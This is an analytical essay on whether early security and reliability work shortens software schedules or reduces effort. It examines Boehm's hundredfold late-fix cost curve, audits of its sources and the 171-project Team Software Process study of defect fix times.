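# Does early security and reliability work speed up software delivery?

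## What the claim says and how it could be true

Engineers usually describe software development as a sequence of stages. Developers and customers settle the requirements, designers plan a structure to meet them, and programmers write the code. Testing then proceeds from small pieces to the whole. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, distinguishes three kinds of tests. Unit tests exercise single components, with stand-ins for the parts around them. Integration tests combine components and examine how they interact. System tests run the complete product, often much as its users will. After release, the product is "in the field". A team that ships weekly or daily goes through the same stages on a smaller scale for every change.

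People make mistakes at every stage of software development. A defect is anything in a product that someone must change to make it correct, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use. Teams look for defects by running tests, by having people review designs and code, and by static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it. No check finds every defect, so each has a yield, which is the share of the defects present that it removes. An escape is a defect that gets past a check, whether or not anyone finds it later. Rework is the effort spent correcting work already done.

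Early work means security or reliability work that a team does before the stage at which a defect would otherwise be found. Moving a check earlier is called "shift-left", after diagrams that draw the stages from left to right.

Many engineers and managers believe that early security and reliability work saves more time than it takes. Steve McConnell's *Software Quality at Top Speed* (1996), an article in the magazine *Software Development*, is a classic statement of this view. McConnell argued that projects with the lowest defect rates also have the shortest schedules, up to the point where a team removes about 95 per cent of its defects before release. Removing more than that, as teams do for life-critical systems such as the space shuttle's, lengthens the schedule. McConnell applied the rule only to low defect rates, however, and thought that attention to other qualities tends to lengthen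 a schedule. Those qualities include robustness, which is the aim of a good deal of security and reliability work.

### Three claims in one

The claim can mean that early security and reliability work reduces total effort, even counting the hours spent on that work. It can also mean that the work shortens the time to first release, the calendar time from the start of a project to its first delivery to users. Or it can mean that the work raises sustained delivery speed, the rate at which a team ships working changes over months or years.

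Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a firm hires outside reviewers who read code while its own programmers keep writing. The reviewers spend 1,000 hours and save the programmers 600 hours of repairs in the last weeks before release. Total effort rises by 400 hours, yet the product ships sooner, because the reviewers worked in parallel and the repairs would have delayed the release. A review can also lower total effort but delay the first release, if it saves hundreds of hours of repairs that would have come after release. And a team that spends two months building automated tests before its first release delays that release, but may then ship every later change faster for years. If the firm withdraws the product after six months, the team never recovers those two months through faster changes.

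In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), Martin Fowler presents the case for sustained speed as two curves of features delivered over time. A team that neglects the internal order of its code is ahead at first, but each change then takes longer because programmers must first make sense of tangled code, and the careful team overtakes it. The argument depends on when the curves cross, which Fowler puts at within a few weeks, based on the opinion of skilled developers. He concedes that nobody can measure the functionality a team delivers, so the curves have no numbers. A later addition to the essay cites a study of 39 proprietary code bases by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg, in which resolving an issue took more than twice as long in low-quality code as in high-quality code. This gap was measured, but it concerns the tidiness of code, which an early security check may not improve.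 *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports that open-source projects that used the AI coding tool Cursor had higher velocity in the short term and greater complexity in the long term.

### The break-even rule

For effort, the condition is arithmetic. Early work saves effort when

(defects removed) × (late fix cost − early fix cost) > cost of the check

The cost-escalation ratio is the effort needed to fix a defect late divided by the effort needed to fix it early. For example, a product might have 200 defects. A review that takes 150 hours and has a yield of one half would remove 100 of them, and fixing each defect at that stage would take one hour.

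| Cost-escalation ratio | Hours saved on 100 fixes | Balance after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 30 | −120 |
| 2.5 | 150 | 0 |
| 10 | 900 | +750 |
| 100 | 9,900 | +9,750 |

The review is the same in every row of the table, so the answer depends only on the ratio. The hundredfold ratio at one end goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that late fixes in 171 projects did not take consistently or substantially more work than early ones, which means a ratio near 1, at the other end of the table. They call the belief in a steep ratio the delayed issue effect.

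There are two decent reasons to expect a ratio above 1. First, mistakes spread. In McConnell's illustration, one sentence of requirements can grow into five pages of design diagrams, 500 lines of code, 15 pages of documentation and a few dozen test cases, all of which need correcting if the sentence was wrong. Second, a reviewer finds the defect itself, whereas a failed test shows only a symptom that a programmer must trace to its cause. But some mistakes, such as a mistyped limit in one line of code, may not spread. "Late" in the rule also has to mean the stage at which the defect would otherwise have been found. If a programmer would have found it in the next day's unit test, the effort of repairing defects in the field is irrelevant to the ratio.

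Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, gives a fuller version of the rule. The model splits the cost of a check into setup and execution, and counts only the defects it finds that earlier checks missed. It also multiplies the late cost of each defect by the probability that the defect would ever have caused a failure in the field, because some never do and removing those early saves nothing. Suppose only one in four of the 100 defects in the example would ever have caused a failure. At a ratio of 10, the review then saves 250 hours of late repairs. The review and the early fixes also take 250 hours, 150 for the review and 100 for the fixes, so the gain falls from 750 hours to zero.

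Vulnerabilities fit this model poorly. Wagner's probability is defined for randomly selected inputs, whereas attackers look for the input that triggers the defect. The model does include the cost of a failure's effects, such as compensation to customers, as well as the cost of repair, and for a vulnerability those effects may be most of the cost. They are also hard to estimate. Wagner varied the model's parameters for an example program of 1,000 lines to find which affected return on investment most, but had to leave out the effects for lack of data. Among the remaining parameters, with interactions included, the cost of repairs in the field ranked second, after the type of document containing the defect, and hourly labour cost ranked last.

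### From saved hours to an earlier release

Wagner measures effort in staff-days and expressly not in calendar time. Converting one into the other takes some knowledge of which tasks must wait for others and which can run at the same time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in its scheduling guidance, *Ten Best Practices*, that the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the earliest date a project can finish. A task off that path usually has float, meaning it can slip somewhat without delaying the finish. Shortening such a task adds to its float but doesn't make the project finish sooner.

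Suppose the project in the example has a ratio of 10 and ten developers, each with 25 hours a week for reviews and repairs, or 250 hours in all. The review and early fixes take one week. They save 1,000 hours of repairs during system test, or four weeks if the repairs divide evenly among the developers. If nothing else holds up the release, the product ships three weeks earlier. But if an outside laboratory also has to certify the product during system test, and would have finished only one week before the original repairs, the certification sets the release date once the repairs shrink by more than a week. The week gained during system test then only offsets the week used for the review and early fixes, so the product ships on the original date, though the team still saves 750 hours of work. GAO tells schedulers in *Best Practice 6* to watch for this, because near-critical paths are likely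 to overtake the critical one.

It also matters when a defect would have surfaced, because one that would have come up only after release takes no repair time before it. Suppose system testing would have exposed 10 of the 100 defects, and users would have reported the other 90 over the following year. The review still saves 750 hours overall. Before release, however, it takes 250 hours and saves only 100 hours of repairs. That adds 150 hours of work, which delays the first release by about three working days for the ten developers. Vulnerabilities often surface only after release, because a program that contains one can still do everything its users ask of it.

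The calculation changes if there is a release gate, a check that a product must pass before it ships, such as a final security test. If the gate would have exposed the other 90 defects, they would have to be repaired before release, when little other work remains to be done in parallel. Early review can then again bring the release date forward by up to three weeks. McConnell describes ordinary testing as working this way, with the product held back when tests show that its quality is too low for release. The time saved depends on what share of the defects the gate finds and on whether managers respect the gate when a deadline is near. The saving is also relative to a project that has a gate but no early work. A firm with neither may well ship first, with the defects still in its product.

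### What good evidence would look like

A convincing test of the claim about release dates would compare projects of similar size, difficulty and staffing, some with early security and reliability work and some without. It would record both calendar dates and hours worked, including the time spent on the early work. It would also keep counting defects after release, because a team that seems quick may have postponed repairs.

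Much of the research on software is observational, meaning that researchers analyse projects whose teams chose their own methods. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) treats the resulting bias as a widespread problem in the field. A team with skilled developers and a patient employer may hold more reviews and also ship faster, and researchers may then credit the reviews for an effect of the developers' skill. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, describe the problem using the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of an outcome among projects that happen to use a practice, p(y | t), can differ from its probability if someone imposed the practice, p(y | do(t)), when a third factor influences both the practice and the outcome. In their test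 case, larger prompts to a language model seemed to yield better code, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect once they held the complexity and length of the code fixed.

Even closely matched projects can differ a good deal. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, paid four software companies in Norway to build the same web-based information system from one specification, with similar tools, team sizes and developer experience. One company finished in 65 days, another in 79, and the other two took more than 81. Defects found in use, weighted for severity, ranged from 10 to 31. The two companies with the most reliable systems were the two slowest, contrary to McConnell's rule. But four projects are too few to settle the question, and one of the slow companies had to replace a developer midway. The spread still gives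 an idea of how large an effect must be to stand out from ordinary variation.

Random assignment would deal with hidden factors, but it is rare on real products. A product takes months or years to build, and hardly anyone will pay to build it twice to compare the results. Even for test-driven development, where programmers write tests before code, *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018) lists only one controlled experiment in industry.

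Single tasks are easier to randomise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised them in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Afterwards the developers estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks with AI allowed had taken 19 per cent longer. Teams' answers to survey questions about their own speed may be wrong in the same way.

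After its follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) thought AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but considered its data an unreliable measure of the effect, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Firms would probably resist a trial of early security work in the same way, because those that believe in their checks would have to drop them on randomly chosen products. Randomising small tasks instead would avoid some of that resistance, but task times alone cannot show whether a product shipped sooner.

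## Boehm's curve and the hundredfold cost of late fixes

The hundredfold ratio rests on figures for the cost of correcting errors in large software systems, which Barry Boehm gathered at TRW, an American defence contractor. Boehm published the first of them in 1976 and drew the famous chart for his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. Menzies and colleagues traced citations for the delayed issue effect back to their origin and found that nearly all led to that book or to related work by Boehm.

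The chart also appears in Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983). Its horizontal axis lists the stages at which a team might detect and correct an error, from requirements through design, code and two rounds of testing to operation. The curve shows the cost to "fix or change" the software, which rises steeply from stage to stage. Boehm attributed the rise to mistakes spreading into later work, which the team must then redo and retest. He also expected late corrections to delay the schedule, but the chart plots only cost.

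### Where the points came from

Besides TRW's figures, Boehm used three outside sources: Michael Fagan's 1976 article on IBM, Daly's 1977 report on the telephone company GTE, and Stephenson's 1976 report on Safeguard, a missile-defence system whose software Bell Labs worked on. Boehm later summed up the four sources in *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a section of a 2010 O'Reilly book. Across the four, a change after delivery fairly consistently cost about 100 times as much as a change during requirements.

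Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether Boehm and Daly measured these figures in hours of work or in total spending, which might include materials and travel. The four organisations never published the individual data points, so nobody can check how many defects lie behind each point on the curve, or whether a few extreme cases raised the average.

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) put rework in the last half of the development process at 10 to 100 times the programmer time of early rework, excluding machine time. Boehm's curve extends further, to fixes made after the software is in use.

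The experiment in Fagan's article measured the effect of formal inspections, in which a small team works through a design or a piece of code looking only for errors. Three programmers designed part of a large IBM operating system and 13 coded it. Coding productivity rose by 23 per cent, after counting the time for inspections and the resulting repairs. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved. Fagan warned that the results could not represent every situation. Still, they are direct evidence that two early checks reduced effort at IBM, and they don't depend on the range of 10 to 100 being correct.

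Fagan, who had come to software from hardware engineering, later recalled that an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the pieces, fixing the design and making the whole batch again. A programmer who finds a wrong line of code the day before release scraps very little, unless other work depends on that line.

### The flatter line

A second line on Boehm's chart, for smaller projects, rises much less. It probably comes from *An Experiment in Small-Scale Application Software Engineering* (1981), in which two student teams at the University of Southern California built the same small interactive program, one in Fortran and one in Pascal. If so, it rests on far less evidence than the steep curve.

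Boehm and Basili (2001) acknowledged this limit in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*. They restated the claim as "often 100 times", explained that they had added "often" deliberately, and put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. At that ratio, the 150-hour review in the example saves a net 250 hours, compared with 9,750 at a ratio of 100. A slightly longer or less thorough review might not save any time.

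Boehm describes a TRW program that checked the specifications of 186 modules for mismatched names, units and formats. It found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time. Staff time would add to that figure, but such a check could pay for itself even if late fixes cost only slightly more than early ones.

People who repeat the hundredfold figure tend to leave out its conditions. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, counted hundreds of journal articles and scores of books that repeat stock phrases about the hundredfold cost. In 2021 a reviewer of the paper by Menzies and colleagues checked four undergraduate textbooks and found the claim of an exponential increase in all of them. McConnell (2001) gave a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 times and cited a range of 50 to 200 times that Boehm and Philip Papaccio had published in 1988. To show that costs could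 go even higher, McConnell pointed to two American space failures of 1999, in which software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But those sums are losses from failures in which nobody could repair the software, so they don't measure how much harder a late repair is.

### The numbers from a training course

Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982, gives a second set of figures that circulates alongside Boehm's. It assumes that an error costing 1 unit to correct during design would cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman described the ratios as based on actual cost data from large projects, citing 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute.

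Laurent Bossavit, a software developer turned consultant, spent years tracing this and similar claims and collected the results in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. In a research note headed *Rubric*, he established that the institute did exist, but as a training operation in Los Angeles for managers and computer professionals. It had stopped using that name before 1982. Any project data behind the ratios must therefore date from 1981 or earlier, possibly as early as 1967, and Bossavit found no such data.

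The way later works cited the ratios is worse than the ratios' origin. In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, Bossavit, writing as Morendil (2016), compared a handful of works that repeat them. A 1995 article honestly cited the course notes and said that Pressman had summarised them. A 2008 thesis dropped Pressman and credited the institute directly, which made a handout look like research. A 2014 conference paper claimed that researchers at the institute had found a ratio of 200 to 1 in 2009, decades after the institute's name had disappeared. That number actually came from an IBM white paper, which had taken it from Boehm and Papaccio.

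Pressman's figures also changed between editions. A reader who owned the first edition reported that it gave 67 units for an error found after release. The figure later became 60 to 100, and no edition that Bossavit consulted explains why. The same reader, who had worked at the British computer maker ICL, remembered IBM reports with figures of the same order of magnitude as Pressman's. Bossavit asked to see the reports and promised to issue corrections if they held up.

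Bossavit found similar confusion around Robert Grady of Hewlett-Packard. Authors cite a 1999 paper by Grady for a chart showing that requirements defects cost more the later a team finds them. *Diseased disciplines* explains that Grady's actual chart covers only defects found after release and compares their cost by the stage at which someone made the mistake. In an earlier article, probably on the same study, Grady acknowledges that repair times were not recorded accurately and that he used averages from other studies instead.

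The audit shows that the Pressman ratios have no traceable source and that many authors cited them without checking. The ratios could still be right, since an IBM instructor may well have had good figures in 1981. Morgan (2018) made this point on a mailing list for safety engineers, objecting to treating unproven claims as untrue. But without a traceable source, the ratios do not add to the existing evidence for Boehm's curve.

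TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports Bossavit's view that the evidence for the curve itself does not meet any reasonable standard of research, and that one study found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction. This criticism goes further than the case against Pressman, because Boehm's sources have names, dates and employers, although outsiders can't inspect their data.

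### Later figures, steep and flat

Menzies and colleagues found nine sources that they classed as based on real project data, four from Boehm and five later ones. Several of the later sources support a steep rise in the cost of late fixes. One is a 1995 report on repair costs at Nortel, a telecommunications company. Another covers 19 organisations with very mature development processes, though it seems to draw on a survey of opinion. At an expert workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the ratio of late to early repair costs on large projects at 137 and 117 respectively, but did not publish their data.

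The best known of the later sources is a 2004 NASA paper by Stecklein and colleagues, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*. It concerns a combined hardware and software system like a large spacecraft, so some late corrections would involve physical equipment. Stecklein and colleagues estimated the ratios by three methods, one of which uses a hypothetical project. In a table in Berry's lecture *Programming During RE* (2022), the highest ratio is 21 by one method, 61 to 78 by another and 157 to 186 by the third. The result is better read as "large" than as any particular number, because it varies by a factor of about eight depending on the method. Berry lists alongside them a 2016 study by Langenfeld in which the highest ratio is 6.7.

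In other early data, the effort to fix a defect hardly rises over the course of a project. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain classes of non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, a ratio of 1.25. At that ratio, the 150-hour review in the example would take far more hours than it saved. At Hughes Aircraft, Willis and colleagues tabulated the effort of fixing more than 66,000 defects by the stages at which they arose and were removed. As far as Menzies and colleagues could make out from partly obscured tables, the effort did not necessarily grow exponentially, or even grow at every stage. These figures have the same weakness as those that show a steep rise, because their raw data are not available.

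### How a flat cost can look steep

Part of the rise may come from the way companies calculate it. A firm often takes everything it spent on a test stage and divides by the number of defects found there. If F is the fixed effort of writing and running the tests, r the effort of one repair and n the number of defects, then

cost per defect = F/n + r

Later test stages find fewer defects because earlier stages have already removed most of them. The cost of writing and running the tests stays roughly the same, so the cost per defect rises even if every repair takes the same amount of time. Jones illustrates this with 16.5 hours for writing tests at each stage, 9.9 hours for running them, 5 hours for every repair and a rate of $75.75 an hour.

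| Test stage | Defects found | Hours per repair | Cost per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 50 | 5 | $419 |
| Function | 20 | 5 | $479 |
| Regression | 10 | 5 | $579 |
| Performance | 5 | 5 | $779 |
| System | 3 | 5 | $1,045 |
| Acceptance | 1 | 5 | $2,379 |

The last defect appears to cost nearly six times as much as one of the first 50. The true cost-escalation ratio is 1.

For the break-even rule, only the repair should count as the late cost. The team will run its acceptance test whether or not a review has removed a defect, so the review does not save those 26.4 hours. It would save them only if it removed enough defects for the team to skip a round of testing. Jones objects to leaving out the fixed costs, because a firm must include them to know its total cost of quality. Including them is reasonable for that purpose, and leaving them out is reasonable when deciding whether a review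 is worthwhile.

This may have inflated Boehm's curve, but nobody can tell without the data. It would not easily produce a factor of 100 by itself. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, the acceptance test would need about 550 hours of fixed effort for its single defect to cost 100 times as much as a defect found in unit testing. That is quite possible on a large military system. Jones adds that in time-and-motion studies, repair times vary little over the course of a project, with some exceptions, and calls the hundredfold claim an urban legend. Jones still thinks that high quality shortens schedules, and that cost per defect hides the benefit.

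Another bias comes from which defects survive. A reader commenting on *Diseased disciplines* pointed out that errors in complicated code tend to go unnoticed for longer and be harder to fix. A complicated fault that appears once a month may reach the field and take a week to repair, but it might have taken four days even if found in the first week. Comparing early finds with late finds would then overstate how much harder delay makes any one defect to fix.

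### What can be said for the curve

Four organisations in different businesses reported ratios of similar size, which deserves some weight. However, they were all building large systems in the 1970s and may have had the same accounting habits. Their agreement makes it likely that late corrections on such systems were much more expensive, but it is weak evidence for the figure of 100 and does not justify applying that figure to a small web service.

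Ladkin (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, defends using a rough ratio anyway. Changes probably multiply at each step from requirements to design, code and tests. Nobody can measure the factors exactly, but someone bidding for a contract has to assume some value, and Ladkin prefers a roughly indicative number to none. Ladkin recalls Boehm arriving at a factor of 4.6, which over three steps multiplies to about 97, or nearly a hundredfold.

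The multiplication applies only to a mistake that starts in the requirements, because a coding error passes through fewer steps. In the review example, a manager who assumes 10 when the true figure is 2 will add a check that takes more time than it saves.

Defects also vary widely in cost, which averages don't show. An early version of *The ROI of Systems Engineering*, by Boehm, Valerdi and Honour, reports that 20 per cent of the defects in the projects they examined caused 80 per cent of the cost of rework. That makes the average defect in the expensive group about 16 times as costly as the average defect in the cheap group. Most of the expensive ones came from poor architecture (the overall structure of the system) or from unresolved risks. In one TRW project, most of the rework arose because the developers had designed a network operating system for normal conditions only. This variation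 in cost may reconcile some of the contradictory data, since Johnson's flat figures cover non-critical defects, which are perhaps mostly the cheap kind.

The missile-defence system that Walker Royce described, with a million lines of safety-critical code, fits this explanation. Its design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and the cost of fixes rose slowly through the later stages, although Boehm's rule for large systems predicted a steep rise. Boehm credited a process that dealt with the architectural risks first. Boehm and Basili wrote that a good structure confines most fixes to small modules.

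If that is right, a flat curve may mean either that late fixes were never expensive on that kind of project or that early work had already made them cheap. We cannot tell which from Royce's single system, because there is no comparable system built without the early work.

### How much early architecture work pays

Boehm later studied total project cost, which avoids counting the cost of individual fixes. In *The ROI of systems engineering*, Boehm, Valerdi and Honour (2008) used 161 projects from the database behind COCOMO II, a model that estimates software costs from a project's characteristics. They compared projects whose teams had defined the architecture and resolved risks very thoroughly with projects whose teams had done so only minimally, and adjusted for the model's other cost factors. The difference in cost was 18 per cent for small projects and 92 per cent for very large ones.

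These numbers are smaller than the hundredfold ratio and more useful. The effect is far larger on large systems, as in the two lines of the 1981 chart. However, the numbers are observational and cover cost but not release dates.

For reliability itself, the same model gives a less comfortable answer. Boehm and Basili report that highly dependable software costs 53 per cent more per instruction to develop than software with low dependability, other things being equal. The return comes in maintenance. Undependable software costs about 50 per cent more to maintain than to develop, while dependable software costs about 15 per cent less. They take a typical lifetime as 30 per cent development and 70 per cent maintenance. Setting the development cost of undependable software at 1, the lifetime costs per instruction are

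undependable: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35

dependable: 1.53 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 1.37

So dependable and undependable software cost about the same overall, not counting the damage that defects do in use. Where that damage is serious, as in a commercial billing system, Boehm and Basili estimate that undependable software costs its owner roughly three times as much overall. They concede that quality may not be free for short-lived software that does nothing critical. In either case, dependable software costs about 50% more before the first release, and the owner can recover that money only afterwards.

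## The test of late-fix costs in 171 projects

Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind Boehm's curve, so Menzies and colleagues tested the delayed issue effect on newer records. They analysed 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their hours and defects in detail. To their knowledge, it was the largest study of the effect. They also published an anonymised copy of the data.

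They also checked whether engineers still believe in the effect. Software engineers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 11 rules of thumb. They agreed most strongly that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production and the least early in development. The 16 who rated this rule gave it a median of 5 out of 5. Thirty researchers from the programme committees of software engineering conferences gave a median of 4 both to this rule and to the more general statement that errors cost more to fix the longer they stay in a system. Those who disagreed about requirements errors mostly thought the cost depends on the development process and on how easily the architecture can change.

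These are small samples, but they suggest that the belief was still common around 2015. The published evidence for it was weaker. Menzies and colleagues reviewed nine sources that Stecklein and colleagues had cited for such ratios in their 2004 NASA paper. Only Boehm's book used real project data, and four used fictitious examples.

### How the developers logged their work

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process (TSP), a development method from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the four researchers, William Nichols and Forrest Shull, worked for the SEI, and Nichols had been closely involved with many of the projects.

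TSP developers plan their own tasks and time them with a stopwatch tool that subtracts interruptions. They review their own work against a checklist of mistakes they tend to make, and then colleagues inspect it. A trained coach checks the records before sending them to the SEI. An earlier check found that 4 per cent of the data was incorrect, 2 per cent was inconsistent and 3 per cent was not credible, which is fairly clean for software research.

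In November 2014 the SEI's database held 212 projects with 47,376 defect logs. Menzies and colleagues left out 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects. The remaining 171 came from 45 organisations in six countries, mainly the United States and Mexico, and included banking systems, consumer applications, engineering design tools and medical devices. According to the paper's summary table, the median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. The longest ran for 1,918 days, and the largest team had 36 people. In the same table, a quarter of the projects have 28 defects or fewer, which appears to conflict with the cut-off of 30, so the table may not cover exactly the projects analysed.

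The study counted a mistake as a defect only if it remained after the stage in which it was made. A typing error found in review counted, for example, but not one that the programmer noticed while still writing the code. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

For each check, such as a review or a test, the researchers calculated

time per defect = total time spent on the check ÷ number of defects found

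If three people inspect a design for 30 minutes and find nine defects, the inspection takes 90 minutes of work, or 10 minutes per defect. Developers had also logged a separate estimate for each fix, but the researchers thought this missed work such as meetings and running tests.

They conceded that their formula can exaggerate the cost of a defect when a long test finds very few defects, as in the earlier table of test stages. Because this biases the method towards showing a steep rise in cost, a flat result is harder to dismiss.

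But the formula also inflates the time per defect for early fixes. Someone who reads code for an hour and corrects six small slips has spent ten minutes per defect, nearly all of it reading. Suppose a review takes 8 minutes of reading and 2 minutes of repair for each defect, and a test takes 3 minutes of running and 10 minutes of repair. The totals are 10 and 13 minutes, although the repair takes five times as long in the test. The study compares only the total time to remove a defect in a review and in a test, so it can't isolate how delay affects the repair.

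### What the times show

Menzies and colleagues define the delayed issue effect strictly. They ask whether late issues are "very much more" difficult to resolve, which they take to mean that the time at a late stage exceeds the sum of the times at all earlier stages:

m_j > m_1 + m_2 + … + m_(j−1)

If every stage meets this condition, the time at stage j must be more than 2^(j−2) times the time at the first stage, which is exponential growth, as in the textbooks. The condition is hard to meet. A coding defect that reaches acceptance test, in which users try the product, has passed through five earlier stages with median times of 10, 10, 12, 14 and 13 minutes, so acceptance test would have to take more than 59 minutes per defect. Five times the code review time, the ratio Boehm and Basili gave for small, noncritical systems, would be only 50 minutes.

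The measured times were far from that. The table shows some of them. Nine in ten defects took no longer than the time in the last column.

| Stage of the mistake | Stage of removal | Median minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requirements review | 8 | 35 |
| | Unit test | 24 | 53 |
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| | Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| | Integration test | 33 | 95 |
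| | System test | 24 | 126 |
| Design | Design review | 11 | 37 |
| | Integration test | 17 | 75 |
| | System test | 13 | 40 |
| Coding | Code review | 10 | 35 |
| | Integration test | 14 | 58 |
| | System test | 13 | 47 |
| | Acceptance test | 16 | 60 |

No row shows a rise like the 40-fold or 100-fold ones that the older charts show before delivery. Menzies and colleagues also tested whether the differences between stages were larger than chance would produce, and only one was. In that case, planning mistakes took three times as long to remove in unit test as in requirements review.

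However, their test would have missed a moderate rise in fix time. It required both statistical significance at the 99 per cent level and an effect size of at least 0.6, meaning that a randomly chosen late fix takes longer than a randomly chosen early one at least 60 per cent of the time. In code review, the 90th percentile fix time is 3.5 times the median. If early and late fix times both have that much spread and follow a log-normal distribution, as repair times typically do, the late median must be about 40 per cent above the early one to reach 0.6. A smaller rise would fail the test no matter how large the sample.

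Larger increases also failed the test. Requirements defects took 2.5 times as long to fix in integration test as in requirements review, but the analysis put the two stages in the same group. Each median is based on at least 30 defects, but the number may not be much higher for requirements defects, and the times vary widely. In system test, the median was 24 minutes and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes.

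In the full results, 13 of the 15 medians for test stages are higher than the median for the first check on the same kind of mistake, one is equal and one is lower. Median fix times in integration test were 1.4 to 2.5 times those at the first check for all four kinds of mistake that have a figure for it. The 15 medians are not independent, but random noise would probably have produced a more even mix of higher and lower ones. Menzies and colleagues report "no evidence" of the delayed issue effect, which is right for the steep rise they defined, but their tables contain some evidence of a modest rise.

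### Whether an early check pays at these times

In these data, the time for early removal already includes the review, so a review saves effort whenever the later repair would take longer than the entire early removal. The break-even rule counts review time separately, so the ratio of 1.3 between system test and code review cannot be used in it directly. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the 150-hour review in the earlier example would waste effort.

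Coding defects took 10 minutes each in code review and 13 in system test. Some of the 13 minutes went on running a test that the team would have run anyway, so code review saves at most 3 minutes per defect, or five hours per hundred, and could easily lose time. For requirements defects that would otherwise reach integration test, review saves at most 20 minutes each, or about 33 hours per hundred. On these figures, reviewing requirements looks worthwhile, while reviewing code takes about as much time as it saves.

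That calculation uses medians because the paper reports no averages, but total effort depends on averages, which can differ greatly from medians. *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, a later SEI report by Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018), includes one company's projects in which the median fix took less time in system test than in code inspection (0.8 minutes against 1.6), but the average fix took more (8.3 against 5.4). A few very slow repairs can make late testing time-consuming even when the typical late repair is trivial.

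### Objections and replies

The data do not distinguish severe defects from minor ones. Menzies and colleagues reply that if expensive outliers were common, they would appear in the upper percentiles. This is a fair answer for defects up to the 90th percentile, but it doesn't cover the slowest tenth. If Boehm is right that a fifth of the defects cause four-fifths of the rework cost, much of that cost may come from the slowest tenth.

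Another objection, made by the software consultant Hillel Wayne in the newsletter Computer Things, is that every project in the study used the heavyweight TSP. The paper gives two answers, which are in tension. It first describes TSP as mainly a better way to monitor a project, too mild a change to eliminate a widespread problem. Time tracking takes less than 3 per cent of a developer's time, weekly meetings at most 2.5 per cent and planning about 5 per cent. Later it describes TSP as a mature process whose primary purpose is to reduce risk, and makes no claims about projects that don't use it.

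The second description seems more accurate. These teams reviewed and inspected their work at every stage, and they removed 44 per cent of their defects before coding began. As with Royce's missile-defence system, this early work may have made late fixes easy. The data therefore don't show how much effort late fixes take for a team that does no such work, which matters more to a manager deciding whether to start.

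The researchers also looked for a steep rise within subsets of the projects, but the two largest subsets contained only 17 and 12 projects. Because the times varied so much, they concluded that they could not check for the effect in groups this small. They could therefore have missed a steep rise that occurred only in, for example, medical devices.

Menzies and colleagues offer five possible explanations for the missing effect, and call each a hypothesis that still needs testing:

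1. It may be a relic of the age of punched cards.
2. It may occur intermittently instead of being a law of software.
3. It may be confined to very large systems.
4. Modern development methods, which expect teams to revise earlier work, may have reduced it.
5. Modern tools may have done so by making large reorganisations of code easier.

The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The third fits Boehm's own chart, which had a flatter line for small projects, and most of the 171 projects were small. If it is correct, the study contradicts how people use the curve more than it contradicts the curve itself.

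For the second explanation, the paper counts five publications that report the effect and three that don't. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) reports the count from the same survey as five on each side. Menzies co-wrote both papers, so critics of the hundredfold figure have also reported a number inconsistently.

They studied 1,356 developers who each wrote the same ten small programs on an SEI training course, and tested five old beliefs about software. They found support for only one, that quality goes together with productivity. This is consistent with the flat ratio in the 171 projects. If every repair takes ten minutes whenever it happens, finding a defect early saves no time, but avoiding the mistake saves ten minutes. The developers wrote programs of 100 to 200 lines in an afternoon, though, so the result may not hold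 for commercial products.

### Reception up to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or formal rebuttal as of late 2026. Greg Wilson, who had taught the curve for more than 20 years, accepted the new result in a 2021 review but wondered how widely it generalises.

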